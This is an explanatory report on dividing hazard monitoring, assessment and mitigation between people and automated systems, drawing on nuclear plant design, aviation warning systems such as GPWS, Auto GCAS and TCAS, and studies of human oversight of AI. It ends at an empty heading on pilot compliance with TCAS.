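# Dividing safety risk work between people and automated systems

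## What safety risk work is and how people and machines share it

Safety risk work means noticing hazards, judging how serious they are and acting to reduce them. Pilots do it when they check their height above the ground, nuclear plant operators when they watch pressures and temperatures, drivers when they brake for a pedestrian, and software engineers when they search code for flaws. Machines now do part of this work in all four jobs. AI developers also do safety risk work, and the hazard is often the behaviour of the machine itself. Engineers have argued since the early 1950s about how to decide which tasks go to people and which go to machines, a decision they call function allocation.

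### Hazard, risk and mitigation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, writes aviation's official definitions for most of the basic terms, and its *Guide to IRM Appendix A Terminology and Benefits of IRM* collects them. A hazard is a condition or object that could cause or contribute to an aircraft accident or incident. Safety risk is the predicted probability and severity of a hazard's harmful consequences. Mitigation means adding defences, preventive controls or recovery measures to lower the probability, the severity or both. Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation.

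Suppose an aircraft at 6,000 feet is flying at 180 knots and descending through cloud at 1,500 feet a minute. Five nautical miles ahead, a ridge rises to 4,500 feet. The aircraft will reach the ridge in 100 seconds at 3,500 feet, which is 1,000 feet below the crest. The ridge is the hazard. The risk is near its maximum because a collision is nearly certain if nothing changes and would probably kill everyone on board. The mitigation is to climb, or to level off within the first minute. Some residual risk remains because the altimeter may be wrong or the pilot may start the climb too late.

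### Monitor, assess, mitigate

NASA's aviation researchers split this work into three functions: monitor, assess and mitigate. *Gap Analysis for the Development of an IASMS for Commercial Aviation Operations* (Stephens and Oza, 2025) describes research plans to 2045 that are organized around the same functions. In the example, monitoring means keeping track of altitude, speed, rate of descent and the height of the ground ahead. Assessing means combining those figures to see that the flight path meets the ridge, and ruling out that the aircraft is on a normal approach to an airport in the valley. Mitigating means choosing the climb and flying it.

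The line between monitoring and assessing is not always clear. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) describes a pilot 100 miles from the destination, flying at 200 miles an hour and burning 100 gallons of fuel an hour, with 40 gallons left. The aircraft needs 50. Every gauge reads correctly, and no single gauge shows a problem. The pilot notices the hazard only by calculating how much fuel the trip requires, so noticing it already involves some assessing.

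The same steps apply to overseeing an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight of AI as a cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. In its example, a radiologist spots a wrong output from a diagnostic tool, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to override it and changes the report. The paper separates deciding from intervening, which NASA combines under "mitigate". This distinction is useful because a machine can carry out an action that a person chose.

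Gaube and colleagues also say that monitoring succeeds only if the information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Wiener and Curry recount an accident in which monitoring failed even though the information was available. In December 1972, an Eastern Airlines L-1011 was flying west near Miami on a clear night, on autopilot at 2,000 feet, while the crew worked on a landing gear light that had not come on. The autopilot disengaged and the aircraft began a slow descending spiral. The instruments showed the descent, an altitude chime sounded in the cockpit, and a radar operator on the ground made an ambiguous inquiry. The crew flew into the Everglades without noticing that they had left their altitude.

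### In, on and over the loop

The "loop" is the repeated cycle of watching, deciding and acting, and writers on automation use three prepositions to describe a person's place in it. A person in the loop approves each action before it happens. A person on the loop watches while the machine acts, and can step in. A person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall results, but rarely acts on a single case. For the aircraft near the ridge, a system with the pilot in the loop would propose a climb and wait for the pilot to accept it. With the pilot on the loop, the system would start the climb and let the pilot cancel it. A person over the loop might work on the ground, setting the minimum clearance for a whole fleet and reviewing the figures each month.

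Each position has a weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates in-the-loop control as the strongest and the slowest, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when there are many decisions. On-the-loop control depends on the supervisor's vigilance, which fades. Over-the-loop control can cover very many cases, but the supervisor learns late about harm to any one person. The book advises layering the three according to the stakes and keeping individual approval for high-value decisions and vulnerable people.

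A distinction by Baum and Laux suggests that the three positions differ in the person's role, not only in the amount of human control. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of tutors who review a teaching AI's answers, draws on this distinction. It explains that the system cannot produce any output without the person in the loop, whereas the person on the loop stands outside the normal process and corrects it. On that account, an approval that someone gives out of habit is not oversight.

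If the person is distracted, the machine's action does not happen when that person is in the loop, but it goes ahead when they are on the loop. Which is safer depends on the action. If an aircraft's automatic system is about to climb away from a ridge, the on-the-loop design is safer, because a pilot who has to press "accept" and fails to may die. If an AI agent (an AI model that takes actions, such as running commands) is about to delete a company's files, the in-the-loop design is safer, because the deletion is itself the hazard and nothing happens until somebody answers.

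Practitioners mostly expect people to become less directly involved over time. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly everyone described a human in the loop as the current default, and many expected a shift to a human on the loop. One participant, speaking about the energy industry, expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in a system grew. These forecasts come from people who build and use such systems, and are weak evidence of whether reducing human involvement will go well.

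### NASA's four levels

In *Examining the Changing Roles and Responsibilities of Humans* (2021), NASA researchers Prinzel, Ellis and colleagues put a version of this expectation into a table. The table has four maturity levels for future aviation safety systems, especially those for air taxis and delivery drones. Each level has a score for how far the machine performs each function.

| Level | Description | Monitor | Assess | Mitigate |
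|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alerts a human | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Automated, with a human as fallback (on the loop) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Autonomous, with a human over the loop | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | Fully autonomous | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A level 1 system would sound an alarm as the aircraft neared the ridge and leave the flying to the pilot. A level 2 system would carry out part of the escape, and a level 4 system would carry out all of it. Prinzel and colleagues call the scores "notional" and do not define what separates a 1 from a 2. They also note that aviation has no completely autonomous systems yet.

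The table's scores reflect an assumption that mitigation moves to machines last, since the mitigation score stays below those for monitoring and assessing until the top level. This partly matches a common view that machines first take over noticing, then judging and finally acting. But monitoring and assessing have the same score at every level, so the table does not support the idea that machines take over noticing before judging.

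Wiener and Curry pointed out in 1980 that control and monitoring can be automated independently. Designers can equip an aircraft with an autopilot that flies while the pilot monitors it, a warning system that monitors while the pilot flies, or both.

In the slides for the 2021 NASA talk, Prinzel and colleagues also reproduce a scale with the opposite order, the ten levels of automation that Endsley and Kaber published in 1999. On that scale, the computer carries out actions alone at level three and from level five upwards, while a person shares the monitoring through level nine. The conflict is partly about wording, because Endsley and Kaber score carrying out an action separately from choosing it, and "mitigate" in the NASA table seems to cover both. Anyone who claims that machines act last needs to specify what counts as acting. This report uses the history of nuclear plants, aircraft,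 cars, software and AI development to test whether tasks moved in the order that the NASA table implies.

### Misses, false alarms and rare hazards

Judging how well a person or machine monitors for hazards requires at least two error rates. The miss rate is the share of real hazards that the monitor fails to flag. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering one usually raises the other. For example, an aircraft terrain warning that sounds earlier will miss fewer ridges but will also sound on more ordinary approaches.

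What the two rates mean in practice depends on the base rate, the share of examined cases that are real hazards. Suppose a machine with a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 1% examines a million cases, of which 100 are real hazards.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hazard | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

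The machine catches 90 of the 100 hazards, which sounds good. But it raises about 10,089 alarms to do so, and under 1% of them are real. Writing *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

When hazards are rare, this fraction depends mostly on the false alarm rate, *f*. Even if a machine missed no hazards, less than 1% of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about 8%, and cutting it to 0.01% would raise it to about 47%.

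So handing monitoring to a machine can leave people with more assessing to do. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking all 10,089 takes about 840 hours, nearly all of it spent on harmless cases. Only one in about 99,000 of the unflagged cases is a hazard. Someone who works with such a machine for months therefore has good reason to doubt its alarms and to assume that unflagged cases are safe, even though the ten hazards it missed are among them.

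People also can't always safely treat an alarm as probably false. Wiener and Curry describe a Texas International DC-9 taking off from Denver when its stall warning went off at about 150 knots. Both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on takeoff before, and the airspeed looked normal, but they had only a split second to decide and aborted the takeoff. The warning was false. The aircraft overran the runway and was severely damaged, and some passengers were injured.

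### Who decides a handover

A handover moves all or part of a safety task from people to a machine. (Gaube and colleagues use the word for the reverse, when a person takes over from a failing AI system.) Handovers are often planned, though tables of automation levels can give the impression that they always are. Who plans a handover matters because designers, regulators and users have different information and answer to different people.

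Designers decide many handovers before any user sees the product. Wiener and Curry's example is the yaw damper, which suppresses a side-to-side oscillation known as Dutch roll. The oscillation is usually too fast for a pilot to control, so manufacturers build the damper in and the crew does not regulate it. The damper fits the NASA order badly because it senses and counteracts the motion, with no earlier stage in which it only warned the pilot. Designers have not always had such clear reasons for their choices. In *The Adaptable and Resilient Safety System*, Krois (2024) observes that safety systems have historically reflected what technology could do, with the remaining tasks left to people.

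Regulators decide how other work is divided. In 1974, the US Congress mandated the ground proximity warning system, an alarm for the kind of descent in the example above. Wiener and Curry credit it with a dramatic fall in crashes into terrain, though pilots often complained about its false alarms. The mandate gave a machine the task of noticing the danger and some of the task of judging it, but left the pilot to pull up. Law can also prevent tasks from being handed to machines. One interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* worked on defence surveillance, where national law keeps humans responsible for lethal decisions however capable the technology becomes.

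The remaining handovers happen gradually through use, without anyone deciding on them. An alert may be introduced as a backup to a pilot's own watch, but after some years of reliable service the pilot may rely on the alert instead of watching. Wiener and Curry asked in 1980 when operators come to treat warning systems as primary devices, and whether that is sound. Prinzel and colleagues include reliance on automation as the main detector of problems in their list of automation's known negative effects. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or its silence without enough checking, is one way these handovers happen.

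Many AI agents ask the user for permission before they act, which formally keeps a person in the loop. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) report in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users approve one request after another until they no longer pay close attention to what they approve. The agent is then in effect deciding alone, even though the log still records a human approval for every action.

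## Comparing people with machines, 1951 to 1983

In 1950, ten psychologists began planning research for the future air traffic control system of the United States. They first had to work out which jobs in that system people would still do. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) approached this question by comparing the abilities of people and the machines of the day. The comparison became known as the Fitts list, and engineers have used or disputed it ever since.

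### The Fitts list

The summary of the 1951 report names six abilities on each side.

| People do better | Machines do better |
|---|---|
| Detection of very faint lights and sounds | Speed |
| Perception, such as recognizing a car from any angle | Power |
| Improvisation | Routine work |
| Long-term storage of information | Short-term storage, with complete erasure afterwards |
| Induction (finding a general rule in many observations) | Deduction (working out what follows from given rules) |
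| Memory (recalling the right experience at the right time) | Doing several things at once |

Some of these entries were based on measurements. The human eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. In one flight experiment, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to start levelling the aircraft by its instruments, and an autopilot would have responded much faster. Fitts and colleagues admitted that other entries were little better than informed opinion, and that nobody could foresee what later machines would do.

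The list divides each of the three parts of safety risk work between people and machines. In monitoring, people have the sharper senses. In assessment, people are better at recalling similar cases, and machines are better at calculating. In mitigation, machines are better at fast, rehearsed responses, and people are better at improvising. The list gives no reason for machines to take over monitoring first and mitigation last.

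Fitts and colleagues also distinguished sensing a faint signal from keeping watch for hours. People are bad at keeping watch because they become bored and inattentive when little happens, and sometimes fall asleep. A controller who has stopped following the traffic also can't take over sensibly in an emergency, because good decisions depend on knowing what happened in the minutes before. The psychologists therefore recommended that machines monitor people. For example, equipment should prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of airspace. Railways already worked this way, with people moving the traffic and mainly automatic equipment guarding against collisions. Such equipment detects a conflict, assesses it and blocks it, so the 1951 proposal would have automated all three functions.

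### Jordan's objection and leftover allocation

The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan criticised the comparison itself in "Allocation of Functions Between Man and Machines in Automated Systems" (1963). To score a person and a machine on one scale, an engineer has to describe the person's work in engineering terms, such as speed, accuracy and load. But once someone has specified a task that precisely, an engineer can usually build a machine to do it, usually better than a person. The comparison therefore keeps favouring machines, leaving people only the tasks that nobody has yet managed to specify.

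Jordan instead treated people and machines as complementary. People are flexible but inconsistent, and machines are consistent but inflexible, so the designer should ask how to combine them. For instance, a terrain alarm applies the same rule on every flight, while the pilot may know that today's approach runs down a valley.

Jordan's principle is a good objection to using the Fitts list as a scoring sheet. It is less fair to Fitts and colleagues, who also wanted human jobs to be active and interesting and wanted machines to catch human mistakes. The principle also doesn't specify which tasks a designer should assign to people and which to machines.

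In practice, many designers used neither approach. They automated whatever they could afford to automate and left the rest to people. Krois noted this habit in safety systems, and other writers called it leftover allocation. Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983) reported in *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions to Human or Automatic Control* that it was common. In 1979 and 1980, their firm had searched the literature and the histories of recent military procurements. Defence regulations required designers to allocate functions deliberately, but the firm found no case in which anyone had done so in an orderly way across a whole system.

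Leftover allocation is flawed because a machine's inability to do a task is no evidence that a person can do it. Pulliam and colleagues made this point with a chart that plots human performance against machine performance. Both people and machines are good at slowly sorting objects by size, but neither is good at weighing many conflicting values. Leftover allocation considers only machine performance, so it can give people a task that neither people nor machines can do acceptably. Pulliam and colleagues advised designers to consider redesigning the system when they find such a task.

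### Ten levels of automation

Dividing work into human tasks and machine tasks also leaves out the many ways a person and a machine can share one task. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles.

| Level | Who chooses and who acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person chooses, and the computer at most carries out the choice |
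| 2 | The computer offers options |
| 3 | The computer offers options and recommends one |
| 4 | The computer chooses an action, and the person decides whether to do it |
| 5 | The computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer chooses an action and carries it out unless the person stops it in time |
| 7 | The computer acts and then tells the person |
| 8 | The computer acts and tells the person only if asked |
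| 9 | The computer acts and decides whether to tell the person |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to act at all, and whether to tell the person |

A burst tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator shows how the levels differ. Hot radioactive water from the reactor flows through the generator's thin tubes and boils clean water around them. If a tube bursts, radioactive water leaks into the steam side, and someone must identify the damaged generator and close its valves. At level 3, a computer would recommend isolating generator B, and the operators could disagree. At level 5, which puts the operator "in the loop", the computer would close B's valves once an operator approved. At level 6, which puts the operator "on the loop", it would announce the closure and go ahead after a set time, such as a minute, unless an operator stopped it.

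Operators currently do this job themselves by following written procedures. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suggest in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025) that automation could take over some of the steps while the operator concentrates on decisions.

The ten levels only cover what happens after somebody has noticed a problem, so they can't be used to tell whether machines take over noticing problems before they take over acting on them. One plant can also be at level 7 for shutting down the reactor and level 1 for working out what went wrong. A model published in 2000 dealt with this by rating each stage of the work separately.

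### Reactors that shut themselves down

The first nuclear reactor, a stack of graphite and uranium built in Chicago in 1942, already had automatic mitigation. A safety rod would drop in automatically if the radiation passed a set level. The rod dropped on the morning of the first successful run because the experimenters had set the level too low. A physicist also stood by with an axe, ready to cut the rope that held up another rod.

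Power reactors have the same kind of protection, called a trip. Sensors measure quantities such as pressure, temperature and neutron flux, and when a reading crosses its limit the system releases the control rods, which stop the chain reaction. Many plants use four sensor channels and trip when any two agree. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of giving a false signal at a given moment, and the channels fail independently. The chance of a false trip is then about 0.06%. If each channel also has a 1% chance of missing a real problem, the system misses it only when at least three channels fail, which happens about four times in a million. Requiring two of four channels to agree therefore lowers both the false alarm rate and the miss rate, which moving one alarm's threshold can't do. The gain shrinks if a single mistake, such as a wrong calibration, affects all four channels.

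Engineers could automate emergency reactor shutdown early because it is simple and nearly always safe. An unnecessary shutdown costs the owner some electricity sales, while a late one can damage the nuclear fuel.

After a trip stops the chain reaction, the fuel keeps producing heat, so the plant must keep cooling it. Engineers divided these later actions between operators and automatic systems mainly by the time available. German designers adopted a 30-minute rule, under which the automatic systems must keep the plant safe for the first half hour without help from operators. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 (1984) instead adds the time allowed for diagnosing the event to the time allowed for carrying out the response.

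Under the German rule, designers can't count on operators' help in the first 30 minutes, though operators may act during that time. If a leak would uncover the fuel in 12 minutes unless a pump starts, designers must make the pump start automatically. If the fuel would stay covered for two hours, they may let operators start the pump.

This history contradicts the order in the NASA table, where mitigation reaches its top score last. The trip automated monitoring, assessing and mitigating together, for a narrow set of conditions. People still diagnosed unfamiliar trouble, which is a kind of assessing. Physics can also reduce a hazard before any person or instrument detects it, as in large water-cooled reactors, where the nuclear reaction slows as the reactor heats up.

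Pulliam and colleagues wanted operators to be able to override automatic control, except in safety features like these. They argued that a safety feature the operator can't control is still controlled by people, namely those who designed and approved it.

### Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania showed how this division could fail. Early on 28 March, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened and the reactor tripped automatically within seconds. The valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

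About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began injecting water. The operators soon cut the flow sharply because one gauge showed a high water level in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, and they had been trained to avoid overfilling it. But the reactor was losing water through the valve, which stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

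The automatic systems detected the trouble and began the right response, but the operators misjudged the situation and undid that response. One possible lesson is that designers should stop operators from interfering with emergency cooling. Another is that the operators needed better information, since they were working with a misleading light and more than a hundred alarms.

The NRC acted mostly on the second lesson. It required plants to show the relief valve's actual position and to display the main safety measurements together. It also required a technical adviser on each shift, reviews of control room design, and emergency procedures that operators could follow from symptoms without first identifying the cause. Some changes added automation, such as the automatic start of backup feedwater. In 1980, the NRC also began sponsoring the research on function allocation that led to NUREG/CR-3331,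 the procedure by Pulliam and colleagues.

### The 1983 procedure applied to one function

Pulliam and colleagues illustrate the result of an allocation with the ventilation system of the reactor auxiliary building, which houses supporting equipment. The system must keep the building at the right temperature and contain any radiation that leaks into it. The main steps, applied to this function, are roughly as follows.

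1. The team asks whether automation is mandatory. It is if the conditions would harm people, if the task is beyond human ability, or if law or safety policy demands it. Operators can control ventilation remotely and have time to do so, so the answer here is probably no.
2. It asks whether human control is mandatory, for example because of a regulation or a labour agreement. If not, the function stays open.
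3. It breaks the function into sensing, interpreting, deciding and controlling, and judges how well people and machines would do each. Holding a steady temperature differs greatly from responding to a radiation leak, so the team splits the function and treats the parts separately.
4. It gives each part to whichever side is clearly better. A thermostat wins the temperature task easily.
5. It gives some remaining tasks to the operators, who are on duty anyway. It can also take tasks back from the machine if operators would otherwise lose track of the plant.
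6. A review team tests the allocation and sends back anything that fails.

In the published example, the equipment runs the fans and heating, controls the dampers (movable plates in the air ducts) in normal operation, and raises alarms. The operator recognizes abnormal conditions, starts the emergency fans and resets the dampers to contain radiation or control a fire. This division does fit the NASA order, because the machine helps detect problems while a person judges and acts. Both patterns appeared in the same kind of plant. Engineers automated fast, simple protective actions early and left people the slower ones that depended on the situation.

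The procedure relies on expert judgement. Pulliam and colleagues put no numbers on the axes of their chart because they thought human and machine performance each combined too many variables to measure. They claimed only that the procedure would make designers consider allocation in an orderly way. It also took design time, which they justified by noting that human error caused about half of the accidents that released radiation, while less than 10% of design effort went into the human role. Those figures don't show that better allocation would have prevented the errors.

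### Bainbridge's argument

In the same year, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", about how automation affects the operators who remain. She argued that designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, but designers make mistakes too, and operators have to deal with the results. Designers also leave operators whatever tasks they can't work out how to automate, which is another case of leftover allocation. The operator's remaining job is mainly to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

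Automation makes it harder for operators to take over when something goes wrong. Manual skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching may handle the controls like a beginner. The operator also needs an up-to-date understanding of the plant. People who control a process by hand develop this as they work, but someone called in suddenly has to develop it during the emergency. Takeovers also demand more skill than ordinary running because they happen when something has gone wrong.

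Bainbridge then cited laboratory studies showing that even motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. And if engineers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't easily check them.

Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Pulliam and colleagues describe a small leak in which an automatic controller keeps replacing the lost coolant from the reserves. By the time an alarm sounds, the reserves may be empty, and the operator's first response is to draw more water from those reserves.

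Finally, Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) argues that the better the automation works, the less often operators have to intervene and the less practice they get. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training. But instructors can't rehearse faults nobody has foreseen, so operators also need general strategies for handling the unexpected.

Bainbridge based her argument on earlier studies, not on an experiment, though later researchers tested parts of it. Her argument applies where a person has to rescue a failing system. It is a much weaker objection to a reactor trip, which doesn't need a person to take over within seconds, and Bainbridge accepted that very fast failures require an automatic response. Much of her argument had already appeared in the 1951 report, which warned about poor monitoring and about taking over without knowing the system's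 current state. Bainbridge added the loss of skill and showed how the problems make each other worse.

### What the 2025 reviews keep and reject

*Function Allocation* (2025), a review of nuclear practice from Idaho National Laboratory, still uses the 1983 procedure's opening questions, which are whether complete automation is mandatory and whether it is achievable. If either answer is no, designers have to divide the work. Being able to automate a task is no longer enough reason to do it, which rules out leftover allocation.

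The NRC staff reached similar conclusions after examining 123 sources. Few cite the Fitts list, but many still match tasks to the strengths of people and machines. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* also reports wide support for levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and for leaving high-risk decisions to people. The staff reject a fixed choice between human and machine. The 111 sources that discuss how to keep people in the loop all favour shifting tasks during operation, for example by giving work back to an operator who has too little to do.

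That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because it is based on a count of papers, which doesn't measure how much shifting tasks improves safety. The review also left out research on driving and discarded any search term that returned more than 1,000 results, although checking reference lists recovered some of the papers this missed. Its case for human decisions relies on the view that machines lack judgement and expertise, but it also says that some machines now match or beat people at tasks once thought uniquely human. Fitts and colleagues warned that such comparisons of ability go out of date.

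The NRC staff's other main criticism is that the old methods assign functions only to people or machines. Some new reactors rely on gravity or the natural circulation of water for cooling, with no operator or powered equipment. The staff want designers to allocate safety functions to these passive features as well. People can still disable them before an emergency begins, for instance by leaving a bypass valve closed after maintenance. At Three Mile Island, closed valves blocked the backup feedwater for the first eight minutes, even though its pumps had started automatically.

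## Aircraft that warn and aircraft that act, from the 1970s

Engineers could automate reactor shutdown early because stopping a reactor is nearly always safe. An aircraft in flight can't stop, and any escape manoeuvre could stall it or take it towards another aircraft. Partly for this reason, engineers built machines that warned crews about the ground and other aircraft decades before they built machines that flew the escape manoeuvres.

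### Warning about the ground

The ground proximity warning systems of the 1970s relied mainly on a radio altimeter, which measures the height above the ground directly below by timing a radio echo. They therefore couldn't detect terrain ahead of the aircraft. A computer checked how quickly the height was shrinking and whether the wheels and flaps were down. If the figures crossed fixed limits, a recorded voice called "pull up".

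This matters for the aircraft in the first section, which is descending at 180 knots towards a 4,500-foot ridge. If the valley floor stays low until the last nautical mile, the altimeter registers rising ground only about 20 seconds before the ridge, when the aircraft is already at 4,000 feet. In those 20 seconds, the pilot has to stop the descent and climb more than 500 feet.

In December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, and 159 people died. The warning had sounded about 12 seconds before impact. The crew pulled up with full power, but they had left the speed brakes (wing panels that help an aircraft descend) extended.

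Later systems compare the aircraft's position and track with a stored map of the terrain. They typically give a caution about a minute before a predicted impact and a "pull up" warning about half a minute before. The pilot approaching the ridge would get the caution three miles away, at 5,000 feet. The aircraft would still be 500 feet above the crest, so the pilot would only have to level off promptly. US regulators phased in a requirement for these systems on airliners in the early 2000s.

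For many years, flying a working aircraft into the ground caused more airline deaths than any other type of accident. Loss of control has since become the leading cause. The warnings probably account for much of this change. But their contribution can't be measured from accident rates, because airlines also gained satellite navigation and better approach procedures over the same decades, and controllers gained their own low-altitude alarms.

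Earlier warnings also don't help if the crew rejects them. In May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia gave its first terrain warning 38 seconds before it hit Mount Salak. The captain suspected a fault in the map and switched the warnings off. All 45 people on board died. In simulator tests, Indonesian investigators found that the crew could have avoided the mountain up to 24 seconds after the first warning.

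### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

Fighter pilots can black out in hard turns because the acceleration drains blood from the brain, and an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes a pilot from an allied country who lost consciousness in an F-16 during a training manoeuvre. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) detected the coming crash, took control and rolled the aircraft upright.

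Auto GCAS carries out all three parts of safety risk work. It uses satellite positioning and a digital terrain map to predict where the aircraft is going, and it starts a recovery when a crash is imminent. *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s Seven Years Ahead* (2020), a sponsored article in Defense One, says that the pilot can override the system but doesn't have to trigger it. Host reports in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* that the F-35A version first prompts the pilot and takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond.

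The recovery starts "at the last instant", according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. In practice, that leaves the pilot roughly a second or two to act first. The system is designed to wait because fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose. An aircraft in a 45-degree dive at 500 knots loses about 600 feet every second. If the system acted five seconds earlier, it would interrupt the dive about 3,000 feet higher and spoil many ordinary attacks, giving pilots good reason to switch it off.

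Waiting also reduces false alarms. When an aircraft is ten seconds from the ground, its pilot is often about to pull up. This is rarely true at the last possible moment, so a much larger share of the cases in which the machine acts are real emergencies. Automatic braking in cars relies on similar late timing. A late recovery, however, leaves little room for error in the map or the predicted path.

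The test results and service record are both encouraging. The U.S. Air Force reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure over 103 flights in a test programme that ended in 2010. Defense One counted nine F-16s and ten pilots saved by August 2020. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the highest count, 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014.

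These counts are fairly good evidence that the system prevents crashes, because it acts so late that few of the pilots would have recovered without it. Calculating a rate would also require the hours flown and the number of equipped aircraft that still hit the ground. The laboratory says that collisions with the ground account for 75% of F-16 fatalities and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of them. Together, those figures imply that it could prevent about 74% of all F-16 fatalities, but the 98% is what the system should be able to prevent, and the counts of saves don't test that figure.

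### How TCAS works

Avoiding another aircraft is harder because it is also moving, and its crew may try to get out of the way too. In 1956, the American scientist John Morrel proposed that a warning system should measure the time until two aircraft are closest, not the distance between them. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, explains how this idea led to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS).

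In its simplest form, the time until two aircraft meet is the distance between them divided by their closing speed. Two jets that are 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 20 seconds. Two aircraft the same distance apart but closing at 300 knots have a minute. An alarm set to a fixed distance would treat the two cases alike.

The simple formula fails when two aircraft drift together slowly. Suppose they are 1.1 miles apart and closing at 30 knots. The formula gives 132 seconds, although a slight turn could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore uses a modified time,

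(*r* − *D*²/*r*) / *v*,

where *r* is the distance between the aircraft, *v* is the closing speed and *D* is a minimum distance that depends on altitude. If *D* is 1 mile, the modified time is only about 23 seconds. TCAS then checks whether the aircraft are also close in altitude or soon will be.

TCAS gives two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory, at most about 48 seconds before the closest approach, tells the crew to look for the other aircraft and get ready. A resolution advisory, at most about 35 seconds before, tells them to climb, descend, level off or keep to certain vertical speeds. Both come later at low altitude. If both aircraft have TCAS, the units exchange radio messages so that their advisories are compatible, for example "climb" for one crew and "descend" for the other.

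Early prototypes of airborne collision avoidance systems worked in staged encounters around 1970, but near busy airports they would have raised so many unnecessary alarms that crews would have stopped trusting them. The US Congress required the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on many aircraft after an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, killing 82 people.

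TCAS detects the hazard, assesses it and chooses the response, and the pilot usually carries the response out. This fits the idea that acting is the last task machines take over, but only if acting means moving the controls. If acting also includes choosing the manoeuvre, TCAS took over much of it from the start.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and he noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS issued an instruction to climb, and the 757's issued one to descend.

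The 757's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew kept descending. The controller, who didn't know about either advisory, repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the advisories began, killing all 71 people on board. The National Academies' *In-Time Aviation Safety Management* (2018) says the Tupolev's crew received conflicting advice from a human and an automated agent, neither of which had information about the other's recommendation.

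The same conflict had nearly caused a much larger disaster in January 2001, when two aircraft carrying 677 people almost collided near Yaizu, Japan. The crew of a Boeing 747 followed a controller's instruction to descend, although TCAS had told them to climb. The other aircraft, a DC-10, was descending as its own TCAS had instructed. Both crews swerved at the last moment, injuring 100 people on the 747. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), published in the month of the Überlingen collision, describes another case, in which a controller told a Boeing 737 to descend seconds before TCAS told the aircraft approaching it to descend.

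ICAO rewrote its procedures in 2003 to settle which instruction takes priority. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They must also tell the controller about the advisory, and the controller must then stop giving that aircraft instructions that change its flight path until the conflict is over.

There are good reasons for pilots to follow TCAS over the controller when the two conflict. Two TCAS units can coordinate their advice in about a second, while the controller normally can't see the advisories and works from slower radar updates. Crews also need a clear rule, because if each could choose which instruction to trust, one might follow the controller while the other followed TCAS, as happened at Überlingen.

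The version of TCAS on both aircraft also had a weakness. It could reverse its advice if the first manoeuvre wasn't working, but not while two aircraft climbing or descending together stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude. According to EUROCONTROL's guide, this weakness appeared in eight other European cases in the five years after Überlingen. Version 7.1, which Europe made compulsory from December 2015, corrects it.

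Stall and ground warnings are exceptions to the priority rule because they outrank TCAS, so a false warning can suppress TCAS advisories. According to the guide, an attacker who fakes satellite navigation signals can set off ground warnings in aircraft cruising high above any terrain. TCAS then stops giving resolution advisories until ten seconds after the warning ends.

### How often pilots follow TCAS

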